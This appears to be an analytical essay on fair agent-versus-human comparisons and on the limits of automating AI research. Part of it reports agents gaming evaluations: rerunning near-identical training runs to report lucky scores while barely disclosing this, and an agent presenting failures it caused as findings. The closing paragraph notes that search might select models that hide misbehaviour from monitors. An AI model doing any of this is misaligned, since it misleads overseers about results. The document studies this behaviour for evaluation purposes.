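In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl objected that such models often generate several solutions, grade them and submit the strongest. She compared this to several students working separately and handing in only their best solution. Human contestants would probably score higher too if the rules allowed them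 to do this. The objection is about the rules of the comparison, so later progress in AI mathematics doesn't resolve it.

A defender of the models could reply that students also try several approaches on scratch paper and hand in one. If a model writes and grades its own drafts without help, its answer is arguably a single attempt too. Riehl's comparison is apt because the drafts may have used far more resources than one contestant has. The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation couldn't verify how much computing the models had used or whether people had helped.

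The same problem can favour the humans. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest in which about 40 strong students and specialists, in eight teams, worked for four and a half hours on 23 questions from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini model answered the same questions.

| Result | Share of questions solved |
|---|---|
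| Average team | 19% |
| o4-mini, one attempt | 22% |
| At least one of the eight teams | 35% |

The model beat the average team by less than one question but answered three fewer than the eight teams combined. As Epoch AI notes, the combined score is something like pass@8 for the humans, compared with pass@1 for the model. The combined score also assumes an oracle that picks the correct answer, whereas teams that pooled their work would have had to decide which answer to submit.

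The average team is probably too weak a baseline, because no team had experts in all four of the advanced subjects. Epoch AI estimates that a fair human score on these questions is between 20% and 30%, a range that includes the model's score. Giving o4-mini eight attempts would have made the comparison with the combined teams more equal, although eight runs of one model may draw on less varied knowledge than eight human teams.

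### Extra attempts have to be paid for

In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues make the main case for including cost in agent evaluations. They compared three elaborate coding agents with much simpler methods on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. One method called GPT-4 again, up to five times, whenever its program failed the problem's example tests. Another did the same but raised the temperature each time.

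The method that raised the temperature was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Two of those agents cost over 50% more than this method, and the third cost more than 50 times as much. The researchers concluded that accuracy alone can't show progress, because developers can raise it with "scientifically meaningless methods such as retrying".

Retrying is still useful to a buyer, since in this experiment it matched more complicated agents at a lower price. The mistake was to credit those agents' accuracy to their design without checking how accurate the same model would be with a few more tries. That is a good reason to include a plain best-of-k baseline in any test of a new search method.

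The cost of a best-of-eight result includes all eight attempts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) counts failed calls, timeouts that incur usage and discarded branches toward the cost of the set-up that produced them. Choosing the best attempt can also cost money. Starace and colleagues estimate that a 12-hour attempt at PaperBench by o1 cost $400 in model usage, and that grading it with a language model cost another $66. At that rate, grading eight attempts to find the best would cost $528.

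Agents can also rank differently depending on whether a comparison counts tokens or dollars. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) identifies agents for which no alternative is at least as accurate while using fewer tokens or less money. Claude Opus 4.1 was in this group on three of eight benchmarks when the comparison used tokens, but on only one when it used dollars. The most expensive model run was in the group on only one of nine benchmarks. This is evidence that expensive models are often poor value, but it doesn't show how much additional attempts with the same model would help.

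Agents aren't always cheaper than people either. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used a METR chart to estimate what agents cost for each hour that a human engineer would need for the same software task. The human rate was $120 per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour for tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 for tasks that take two hours. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per hour on the longest tasks that it could complete half the time, so a single attempt cost more than hiring a person to do the task.

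Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high. The method may also overstate the cost of a typical task, because it uses a spending limit high enough to cover much longer ones. The figures describe models from 2025 and tasks that need little computing beyond the language model. They are still a reason for evaluators to check the price before assuming that eight attempts by an agent cost no more than one engineer.

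### The right comparison depends on the question

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between researchers, who want to know what makes a model better, and buyers, who want to know which system to use. Dollar costs are awkward for researchers because prices fall over time and large providers may have lower costs for reasons unrelated to the model. Researchers can instead compare systems that use the same amount of computation. Buyers care about today's price, so a comparison in dollars should give the date of its prices.

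Comparisons with people need a similar distinction.

| Question | Agent's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Can one run of the agent replace one engineer's attempt? | Average attempt | Average attempt |
| Which produces the better result for a given budget? | Best of the attempts that the budget buys, chosen without test scores | Best of the attempts that the same budget buys, chosen in the same way |
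| How good a solution can the agent produce at all? | Best of many attempts by test score | Best known human result |

An employer who plans to run the agent once and use the result needs to know the average score across attempts and the share of attempts that fail. A best-of-eight score would usually overstate the result of a single run.

A buyer with a fixed budget can use the best of several attempts if they can identify it. The human baseline should allow the same selection. If the budget pays for three engineers, the baseline should be their best submission, chosen by the same kind of validation score that the agent uses. Comparing the agent's best attempt with the engineers' average would give only the agent the benefit of selection.

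Oracle selection makes sense when the question is whether a capability exists. A safety evaluator may worry more about missing a dangerous ability than about overstating it, and someone with a better way to check solutions might later identify good ones that the agent produces but can't reliably pick out itself. But the resulting score is an upper bound, and a headline such as "agent beats engineers" presents it as ordinary performance.

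### One comparison under four budgets

The following example uses published figures for time and GPU use, but invented scores. An engineer's attempt takes one eight-hour working day and uses one GPU throughout. Each attempt by the agent, Malena, takes 24 hours on one GPU. Engineers score 70 on average and the agent scores 60, both with a standard deviation of 10. Both sides choose their best attempt by a validation score that reflects both quality and luck, with the standard deviation of luck half that of quality. Under the earlier formula for noisy selection, choosing from k attempts this way gains 89% of what an oracle would gain.

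According to *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, a 24-hour attempt with GLM 5.2 costs $12.12 in model usage and $24 to $85 in GPU time, or $36 to $97 in total.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Information Research Scientists* reports a median US wage of $67.74 an hour in May 2024, used here for the engineer. Its *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) reports that wages make up 70.0% of what private employers pay for labour, so the full cost including benefits is about $97 an hour (67.74 / 0.70). Eight hours of the engineer's time cost about $774, and eight hours of GPU time add $8 to $28.

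The engineer's attempt therefore costs about $780 to $800. The same money would pay for eight attempts by the agent if GPUs are expensive, or 21 if they are cheap. Even with expensive GPUs, a day of the agent's work costs about as much as an hour of the engineer's.

| What both sides get | Agent's attempts | Engineers' attempts | Agent's expected score | Engineers' expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
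| One attempt | 1 | 1 | 60.0 | **70.0** |
| 24 elapsed hours, agent on one machine | 1 | 1 | 60.0 | **70.0** |
| 24 elapsed hours, agent on eight machines | 8 | 1 | **72.7** | 70.0 |
| 24 GPU-hours | 1 | 3 | 60.0 | **77.6** |
| About $800, expensive GPUs | 8 | 1 | **72.7** | 70.0 |
| About $780, cheap GPUs | 21 | 1 | **76.9** | 70.0 |

The same engineer beats the same agent by ten points when each side gets one attempt, but loses when each side gets the same amount of money.

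Comparing by elapsed time alone doesn't give a clear answer, because any number of machines or people can work at once. With eight machines, the agent beats one engineer. But eight engineers could also work in parallel, and their best submission would score 82.7 on average.

AIRA2 illustrates the difference between elapsed time and GPU-hours. With Gemini 3.1, it reached a percentile rank of 81.5 after 24 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 72.7 for the strongest earlier agent. At 24 GPU-hours, its percentile rank was 71.7, about level with the earlier agent's final score, although Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe AIRA2 as ahead at that point. The amount of computation in a GPU-hour also depends on the GPU. AIRA2 ran on H200 GPUs, which are considerably more powerful than the A100 that Malena used.

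Matching GPU-hours favours the engineers most in this example, because each uses a GPU for only eight hours. It also leaves out wages, so it compares three engineers who cost about $2,400 with a single agent attempt that costs at most $97. This match would make sense for a laboratory with plenty of staff and very few GPUs.

### How easily the result by money changes

The agent's 2.7-point lead at $800 depends on several assumptions. One is that the standard deviation of luck in the validation score is half that of quality. If it is twice that of quality, the best of eight attempts scores 66.4, the best of 21 scores 68.4, and the engineer wins at either GPU price.

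Checking the agent's work also costs money. Suppose a colleague spends an hour reviewing each solution, at $97 an hour. With expensive GPUs, this doubles the cost of an attempt, so the budget pays for only four attempts. Their expected best score is 69.2, slightly below the engineer's. To be worth its price, the review would have to improve the choice of solution or catch a serious error.

A higher wage increases the number of agent attempts that cost as much as a day of human work. The median researcher at a software publisher earned $237,990 a year, so a day of their work costs as much as 13 attempts, even with expensive GPUs. Engineers at leading AI companies may earn much more, but they may also score higher than 70.

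The size of the budget matters too. With expensive GPUs, the agent always gets eight attempts for each engineer's attempt, but its lead disappears as the budget grows:

| Budget | Agent's attempts | Engineers' attempts | Agent's expected score | Engineers' expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | 8 | 1 | **72.7** | 70.0 |
| $1,600 | 16 | 2 | **75.8** | 75.0 |
| $3,200 | 32 | 4 | 78.5 | **79.2** |
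| $6,400 | 64 | 8 | 81.0 | **82.7** |

Going from one engineer to eight adds 12.7 points, whereas going from eight agent attempts to 64 adds only 8.2. At the smallest budget, the agent's score is already the best of eight attempts, so it includes the large early gains from selection, while the engineers' score comes from a single attempt. When both sides can make many attempts, the engineers' higher average score matters more than the agent's lower price. With cheap GPUs, the agent gets 21 attempts for each engineer's attempt and stays ahead at all four budgets.

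Assuming that attempts vary equally on both sides probably favours the agent, because its attempts all use the same model, while different engineers have different knowledge. Three parallel Malena sessions scored only about one percentile point higher than one session, although the three shared a GPU. If the agent's standard deviation is 5 instead of 10, and the noise is reduced in proportion, its best of eight attempts scores 66.4 and the engineer wins at $800.

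### What to report

Evaluators can't anticipate every question readers will have, but they can publish enough detail for readers to calculate the comparison they need. Existing standards already require some of this detail. *RSI-Master* (2026), which sets rules for experiments in which agents improve models, prohibits reporting only the winner of a best-of-N run or concealing failed repeats. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires details of the people in a human baseline and of any important differences between their test and the model's, which clearly include unequal numbers of attempts.

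A report on an agent-versus-human comparison should include:

- the question that the comparison is meant to answer
- the number of attempts on each side, including crashes, early stops and discarded runs
- the score that picked each submission, and who or what could see that score during the attempt
- the result of every attempt on every task, with the average next to any best-of-k figure
- the number of people, their qualifications, how the evaluator recruited them, and the tools and hours they had
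- elapsed hours, GPU type, GPU-hours and model costs for each side, with the date of the prices
- wages and any human time spent preparing the task, checking solutions or choosing between them
- the reason for any difference in how the evaluator selected or averaged the two sides' results

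## Deciding what the scores imply for automated research at scale

If 64 cheap attempts and a good way of choosing among them can beat an expert on one task, then thousands of agents might do research much faster than people. Many forecasts of very rapid AI progress depend on some version of this argument. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers take AI's growing role in leading companies' research as evidence that full automation is on the way. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that many copies of an automated researcher could speed up research by running in parallel, day and night, for as long as there is enough computing power. They consider at least some acceleration plausible but warn that benchmark results may not carry over to real research.

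For the argument to hold, research has to resemble the tasks on which agents do well in four ways:

- The score that picks the winner tracks what the researchers actually want.
- The team can afford to test every candidate.
- The attempts differ from one another.
- Each result gives later work something to build on.

In a Kaggle competition, the organiser has already chosen the question and the metric, and a test usually takes minutes or hours. Even under these conditions, validation scores mislead agents, and repeated attempts from scratch soon stop producing better results.

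### What 64 experiments cost

Suppose a team has 64 ideas for training a language model more efficiently, and the ideas' true quality is normally distributed. If the score measures quality without error, the best of eight ideas is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean and the best of all 64 is 2.34 above, so testing the other 56 adds 0.92 standard deviations. The table shows what that gain costs for a short experiment and a long one, at $2 per GPU-hour.

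| | One GPU for an hour | A thousand GPUs for a week |
|---|---|---|
| One experiment | $2 | $336,000 |
| Eight experiments | $16 | $2.7 million |
| 64 experiments | $128 | $21.5 million |
| Extra cost of going from eight to 64 | $112 | $18.8 million |

Almost any team would pay the $112, but the $18.8 million is harder to justify. If the final training run costs $1 billion and a one-standard-deviation improvement in quality saves 1% of that, the extra tests save another $9.2 million, about half of what they cost. If the same improvement saves 5%, the extra tests save $46 million, which is more than they cost.

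The time experiments take can matter more than their cost. A team with 1,000 GPUs needs 64 weeks to run all the long experiments, no matter how many agents it has.

At $12 per attempt, the price for Malena with GLM 5.2, model usage for 64 attempts costs $768. That is six times the GPU bill for the short experiments and less than 0.01% of the bill for the long ones. Faster and cheaper language models therefore mainly speed up research with short experiments.

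### Small experiments as a filter

A team can avoid most of this cost by testing its ideas on small models first and scaling up only the most promising. How well this works depends on the correlation between an idea's results at small scale and at full scale. In the next table, the team runs the one-hour experiment on all 64 ideas. It then either adopts the winner after a single large run, or runs the week-long experiment on the top eight and adopts the best. Each cell gives the approximate true quality of the final choice, in standard deviations above the mean.

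| Correlation between small and full scale | Winner only (about $336,000) | Top eight (about $2.7 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.4 |

Testing all 64 ideas at full scale would give a gain of 2.3 for $21.5 million. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the team can use small experiments to get most of that gain for an eighth of the money, if it can still run eight full-scale experiments. If the team relies on the small experiments alone, the gain is 1.2, less than it would get from testing eight random ideas at full scale.

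The correlation between small-scale and large-scale results can also be close to zero or negative. For example, a technique that stops a network from memorising its training data can raise the score in a small test that repeats the same examples many times, but may add nothing to a large run that uses each example once. A long search increases this risk because it keeps every change that raises the small-scale score, including changes that work only at that scale.

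When *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shrinks an experiment, it requires the small version to rank the existing methods in the same order as the published results. This is a sensible minimum, but it is easy to pass by luck when there are few methods. Three methods have six possible orders, so an uninformative experiment passes one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five methods. The check also covers only known methods, and a new one may scale differently.

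### Inventing a method instead of tuning one

MLS-Bench tests whether agents can invent machine learning methods that work beyond the experiment that produced them. In each of its 140 tasks, the agent can rewrite only one component of a program, such as a network layer or an optimiser. A cap on model size prevents the agent from winning with a bigger model. The agent starts with the code of at least three strong human methods, and its own method has to work in at least three settings, such as different datasets.

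For each metric, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 0.5. The task score is the geometric mean over the settings. Suppose an agent's method scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 in three settings. Its ordinary mean is 0.5, the same as the best human method's, but its geometric mean is (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.36. So a method can't make up for failing in one setting by doing very well in another.

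Lyu and colleagues ran five models on the full benchmark, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents were far from reliably matching the human methods, and they were better at tuning than at inventing. More search, compute and background material didn't solve the problem. Experts who read the solutions rarely found a new mechanism, and the agents often gave weak reasons for the ones they did propose.

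Running all 140 tasks takes only about 705 hours on an H100 GPU, or five hours per task, so the compute needed for testing is unlikely to be the main reason the agents fell short. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

### When every attempt has the same idea

The essay *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* gives an example of attempts that hardly differ. Agents tried to speed up the training of a small image classifier. Claude Fable 5 broke the record by training on smaller images early on and larger ones later. Two other models improved on their starting program by about 23%, mostly by shortening the training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75, a change that every run of both models made. Both models considered the idea that broke the record, and one listed it, but neither tried it.

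More attempts by those two models would mostly have tested slightly different training lengths. Suppose that half the variance in quality comes from the central idea and half from the details, and that every attempt uses the same idea. The best of 64 attempts then gains 1.66 standard deviations instead of 2.34. The loss is larger if an important advance needs a different idea, because tuning the details will not produce a new idea.

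Epoch AI, a research organisation, found the same weakness when it tested six models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had difficulty picking out the key findings. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. An agent that settles for its first attempt misses most of the benefit of repeated attempts unless its scaffold forces it to try again.

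### Choosing ideas before testing them

When experiments are expensive, a team has to choose among ideas before testing them. Baig, Joren and Benton used TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairwise comparisons between proposals for AI safety experiments, to measure how well language models make this choice. The right answer is the proposal that experienced safety researchers preferred, and Baig and colleagues estimate that such researchers pick it 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time and the worst about 41%, where guessing gives 50%. With 92 comparisons, the standard error is about five points, so even the best result is only about two standard errors above guessing.

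These accuracies allow an estimate of how much choosing from a larger pool would add. If quality and errors of judgement are both normally distributed, and a judge picks the better idea in a share p of pairs, the correlation between judged and true quality is sin(π × (p − 0.5)). Multiplying this correlation by the expected maximum gives the expected quality of the chosen idea, again in standard deviations above the mean.

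| Judge | Correlation | Best of eight ideas | Best of 64 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1.42 | 2.34 |
| Experienced researcher, 77% | 0.75 | 1.07 | 1.76 |
| Claude Fable 5, 60% | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The researcher choosing from eight ideas does better than the model choosing from 64. The calculation assumes that the pairs in TASTE are typical and that the researchers' preferences are correct. Researchers often disagree about which ideas are promising, and good ideas can look bad at first, so the true correlations may be lower for both judges.

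A model that judges its own work may also be biased. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. An agent with this bias could receive a better solution from a colleague and still submit its own.

### Results that later work can rely on

Sharing a population of programs helps agents on Kaggle tasks because each new program starts from one that already works. Research builds on earlier conclusions, and a wrong conclusion can be much harder to spot than a program with a low score.

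*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An agent that built on this finding would start from a false premise, and running more agents would only spread the error faster.

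Small error rates compound when a project depends on many conclusions. If a project depends on ten conclusions, each right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten are right only 35% of the time. People make such mistakes too, but a research programme with thousands of agents would need to check far more conclusions than human reviewers could read.

### Two questions without an automatic score

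Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions with no fixed metric. In their method, *shadow evaluation*, an agent writes a paper on the central question of a good paper that isn't yet public, and an author of the original paper reviews the agent's paper as a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewer has spent months on the same question.

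One experiment took its research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The first paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them, and the second was about how a model for tabular data can detect that new data differ from what it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for model usage, extra GPU credits and open web access. It worked in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold.

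The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the runs, nine of 11 surveyed collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The researchers intervened three times, to repair a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day, and request clearer writing.

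Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents' first hypotheses were similar to the human authors', but they gave them up after small, weak tests. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other, the agent tried a handful of possible signals, found that none worked and concluded that no useful signal existed.

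A bigger budget would probably not have helped, because both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, 2026) also found that agents were impatient and managed their resources poorly.

The study doesn't show what the best of many attempts could achieve, because each question had only one main run. But someone would have to review the attempts to find the best one. If an author needs two days to review a paper properly, reviewing 64 papers would take 128 working days, or about half a year.

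Language models could do the reviewing more cheaply, and the agents in this study used AI reviewers. Over 15 rounds of revision, the built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, without changing the approach. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the reviewer would accept good work or just rejects everything, because neither paper was good. A reviewer that rejects everything is useless for choosing among 64 papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns against relying on that tool alone.

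Human peer review is another possible score, but it is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 16 of them has an 81% chance of getting at least one accepted. Sakana submitted three papers generated by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. To interpret such a success, readers need to know how many papers were submitted as well as how many were accepted.

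Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a broader test with 25 research challenges, in which agents had 12 hours to design their own experiments and metrics. All five models fell below the target.

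### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval sets a fixed metric and lets agents choose the method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither agent had seen.

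Fable 5's technique gave no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but the model seems to have copied methods already available to it, and the technique made training slower. At similar training times, the legitimate part of the technique achieved 15% of SDPO's gain.

Both agents also used best-of-k selection misleadingly, by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the lucky scores. Even if a change has no effect, the best of 16 runs will on average score 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. In its notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own. An evaluator can prevent this by running the finished method and the baseline equally often with new random seeds and comparing their averages.

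By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the shadow evaluations, where agents abandoned attractive claims and reported negative results. A fixed metric may have encouraged the reruns in InnovationEval, but the contrast could also come from the different models and tasks in the two studies.

Owen and Bye also report results for newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results, so neither matched the original. These agents therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one. However, the evidence comes from a single paper, and other techniques may be easier to find or implement.

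One ResearchGym run beat a published solution, but successes were rare. If every run had the observed one-in-15 chance of beating the best baseline, a team would need 34 runs for a 90% chance of at least one success. This could be worth the money if a reliable test can identify the success. But with one success in 15 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from well under 1% to about 30%, so the team can't know in advance whether 34 runs are enough.

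### Research tasks on which agents already win

AIRA2 beat the best published results on six of the 20 research tasks in AIRS-Bench, not counting five wins that Hambardzumyan and colleagues discounted as unfair. The published results came from researchers trying to advance their field, so matching them is harder than matching an average Kaggle entry.

Other agents have improved research tools, as AIDE² did when it rewrote its own scaffold. In a test by Prime Intellect, 18 models tried to shorten the training of a small language model. Each run had eight H200 GPUs and up to eight days. Kirgis and colleagues list this test among the experiments in which agents beat a human baseline. Prime Intellect is unsure whether the methods would work at larger scale, so the value of these wins, like that of the 64 ideas above, depends on whether results from small experiments hold in large ones.

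In a 2026 Anthropic project by Wen and colleagues, parallel agents also made progress on an alignment problem. The agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of the problem people will face if they have to supervise models more capable than themselves. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Wen and colleagues reported an improvement over a limited human comparison. The agents could search for so long because the trained model's performance gave them an automatic score.

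These successes show that agents can sometimes do better than researchers when a program can grade the result. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) calls such areas *verifiable*, meaning that tests, exact answers, simulators or labels decide whether an output is correct. People disagree about how much of AI progress depends on work like this. Training loss, speed and cost are measurable, and improving them may be enough to make models much more capable. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect quick gains in efficiency but doubt that these will lead to explosive progress. They took part in the shadow evaluations and acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate. The shadow-evaluation paper says it is unknown how much frontier AI development relies on open-ended research.

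### How much faster research as a whole could become

Kapoor and Narayanan also point to Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process speeds up when only part of it becomes faster. If agents speed up a share f of the work by a factor of s, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. The table assumes that agents do their share of the work 100 times faster than people.

| Share of the original time that agents speed up | Speed-up of the whole project |
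|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times |
| 99% | 50 times |

The remaining share can include human decisions, data collection and waiting for large experiments. A week-long training run still takes a week even if agents write the code in a minute. Agents can start more runs at once only if there are enough GPUs.

Evidence conflicts on whether compute limits automated research. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* concludes that it isn't the bottleneck for current agents, which is consistent with the unspent budgets in the shadow evaluations and the results of MLS-Bench. But these results come from agents that use their resources poorly. Agents with better judgement would have more experiments worth running and could soon run out of GPUs.

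Computing for experiments may also grow more slowly than the capacity to run agents. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, that capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' total computing power grew 2.6-fold. If a company keeps the same split of chips between agents and experiments, and the experiments depend mainly on raw computing power, the computing available for experiments per unit of agent work falls by 43%. The company could give more chips to experiments, but it would then run fewer agents.

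### Which research suits repeated attempts

The table applies these conditions to common kinds of AI research.

| Work | How to judge a result | Cost of one test | Value of many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a GPU kernel | Correctness tests and timing in the program that will use it | Seconds to minutes | High |
| Improving a model on a fixed dataset | Score on hidden validation data | Minutes to hours | High, if selection is reliable |
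| Finding a better training method | Small experiments, then a few large ones | Hours to weeks | Moderate; depends on how well small results predict large ones |
| Choosing the design of a very large training run | Performance of the finished model | Weeks on thousands of GPUs | Low at full scale |
| Choosing a research question or deciding whether evidence answers it | Expert judgement | Days of an expert's time | Low with current AI judges |

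Many projects combine several of these. A researcher can choose the question and design a fair test, have agents make hundreds of attempts at the engineering, and then check the best few. The repeated attempts save engineering time even if the agents can't do the whole project alone.

Safety research could benefit less than capabilities research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that safety is harder to measure, partly because an AI system may hide its misbehaviour. If agents make many changes to a model and keep the version with the fewest detected violations, they may select one that is better at avoiding detection. The same search would work as intended for a measure such as training speed, which can be timed with consistently little error.
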